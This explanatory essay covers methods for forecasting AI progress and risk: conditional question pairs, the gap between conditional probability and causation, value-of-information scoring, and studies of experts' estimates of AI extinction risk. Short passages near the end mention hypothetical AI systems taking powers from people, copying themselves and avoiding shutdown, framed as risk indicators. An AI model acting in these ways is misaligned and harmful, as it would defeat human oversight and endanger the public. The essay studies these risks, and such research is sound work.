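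Forecasting records matter more when a model depends on its authors' guesses, as the AI Futures Model often does. Three members of the AI Futures Project did well in the AI Digest survey, with Jonas Vollmer placing 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three did worst on a question where they had expected too much progress. Their rankings are a reason to take their guesses about next year seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their guesses about how quickly AI will improve itself without human researchers, which the survey couldn't test.

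### Conditional questions

So far, it has been hard to decide what an early result implies about a distant date once the result is known. Forecasters can state the connection in advance by answering a conditional question. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes how the platform pairs a "parent" question about an earlier event with a "child" question about a later one. Users forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No.

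In Metaculus's example, the parent question was whether Microsoft's Bing would have 5% of the search market by March 2024. The child question was whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community estimated a 56% chance of that fall if Bing reached 5%. Forecasts on the pair can reveal that two people who agree on the chance of each event disagree about how the events are connected.

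When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the branch that didn't happen. The other branch stays open until the child resolves and is scored then. A prediction market has to return traders' money if the condition fails, and Alexander gives this as one reason markets have been slow to offer conditional questions. Metaculus also allows a child question with a numerical answer, so forecasters can give a full distribution in each branch.

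In a conditional question about timelines, the parent might be whether METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours before 2028, and the child might be the year AGI arrives. A modeller can answer it by splitting simulated runs into those that reach 40 hours in time and those that don't, then recording the median AGI year in each group. If the medians are 2030 and 2036, the modeller has committed to a six-year difference before seeing the result, and can't easily claim later that falling short of 40 hours makes no difference.

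This commitment makes the reasoning clearer but doesn't show that it is correct. The size of the update is itself a long-range forecast, and nobody can score it until the child question resolves.

### Why a conditional probability is not a causal effect

A conditional forecast can be accurate even if the condition has no effect on the outcome. A forecast that AGI by 2035 is more likely if spending on AI doubles therefore doesn't show that more spending would bring AGI closer. Alexander gives the example of forecasters who think a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. They could be right even if the party in power had no effect on the economy, because an already bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue.

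The same can happen with AI spending. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI is easy or hard to build. If it is easy, spending has an 80% chance of doubling, because investors see good results, and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. If it is hard, both chances are 20%. Suppose also that the extra spending itself makes no difference. The conditional probabilities are then:

- AGI by 2035 if spending doubles: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%
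- AGI by 2035 if it does not: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

The 36-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the common cause, so a government that forced companies to spend less would not change the probability of AGI.

Someone who only wants to update a forecast doesn't need to know whether spending causes progress. Higher spending is evidence that AGI is easy to build, even if the spending itself has no effect. Causation matters when people use the forecast to choose a policy or to test a model's claim about what causes progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions about different investment and diplomatic choices because policymakers want to know what their decisions would change, but an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't tell them that.

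Forecasters can reduce the problem by adding the likely common causes to the condition. For example, they could compare high and low spending in cases where AI had made equal progress until then. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human crowd. Alexander notes that AI forecasters could handle them, and that at least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and see what happens.

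### Conditional trees

A conditional question is useful only if the answer to its parent question would change the long-range forecast, and the answers to popular questions may not. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find questions that would. A conditional tree starts with an early event and branches according to whether it happens. Each branch can lead to a later event, and each path ends with a probability of the long-range outcome.

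The researchers measured each question's value of information, meaning how much forecasters expect the answer to change their long-range view. A large change counts for little if the event almost certainly won't happen. A simple version of the measure uses the Brier score. Let q be the probability of Yes, and let a and b be the long-range probabilities after a Yes and after a No:

value of information = q(1 − q)(a − b)²

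This is the expected improvement in the long-range Brier score. Dividing it by the improvement from knowing the long-range outcome gives a percentage of the maximum possible improvement.

The steady and accelerating curves show how much the choice of question matters. Suppose a modeller thinks the two equally likely, and gives AGI by some date an 80% chance if growth accelerates and 20% if it is steady. With the same spread of one doubling, three possible questions compare as follows:

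| Question | Chance of Yes | AGI by the date, if Yes | AGI by the date, if No | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of at least 9 hours after 12 months | 50% | 55% | 45% | 0.8% |
| Horizon of at least 163 hours after 24 months | 50% | 75% | 25% | 24% |
| A rare but dramatic breakthrough | 2% | 95% | 49% | 1.7% |

The two-year question is about 30 times as valuable as the one-year question, although both use the same measurement. The breakthrough would change the forecast most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is not worth much on average.

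McCaslin and colleagues applied the idea to the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would greatly change their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

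For comparison, the researchers took the AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). The best question overall, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, had 6.3% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. A question about revenue from deep learning had 1.7% and would be much easier to resolve.

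Eight people is a very small sample, and McCaslin and colleagues say the process took a lot of work. The platforms also had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction. More fundamentally, the measure records how much people expect to change their minds, not how much they should, so someone with a mistaken view of AI could rate a useless question highly.

The experts' answers also show how easily readers can mistake a conditional probability for an effect. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems took important powers away from people by 2030, for example by blocking many citizens from voting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such a warning might lead governments to act and reduce the risk. But the event would also be evidence that AI was dangerous, and the experts may have given this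 more weight. Only four to six of them answered each question. In another of the institute's studies, worried participants expected the risk to fall after warnings that involved many deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants expected one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

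The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the worried group gave it 88%, but the two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many of its capabilities, were weak tests of these views. One of the strongest tests was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

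Metaculus has since opened some of the interview questions to everyone in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series with the extinction question, four of the most informative early indicators, and four conditional pairs that link them. The indicators can resolve long before the series ends in 2100, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. If forecasters don't, that would show the stated connections were unreliable, but if they do, it would show only that they had kept to them. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust a group's view of 2100 if the group turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.
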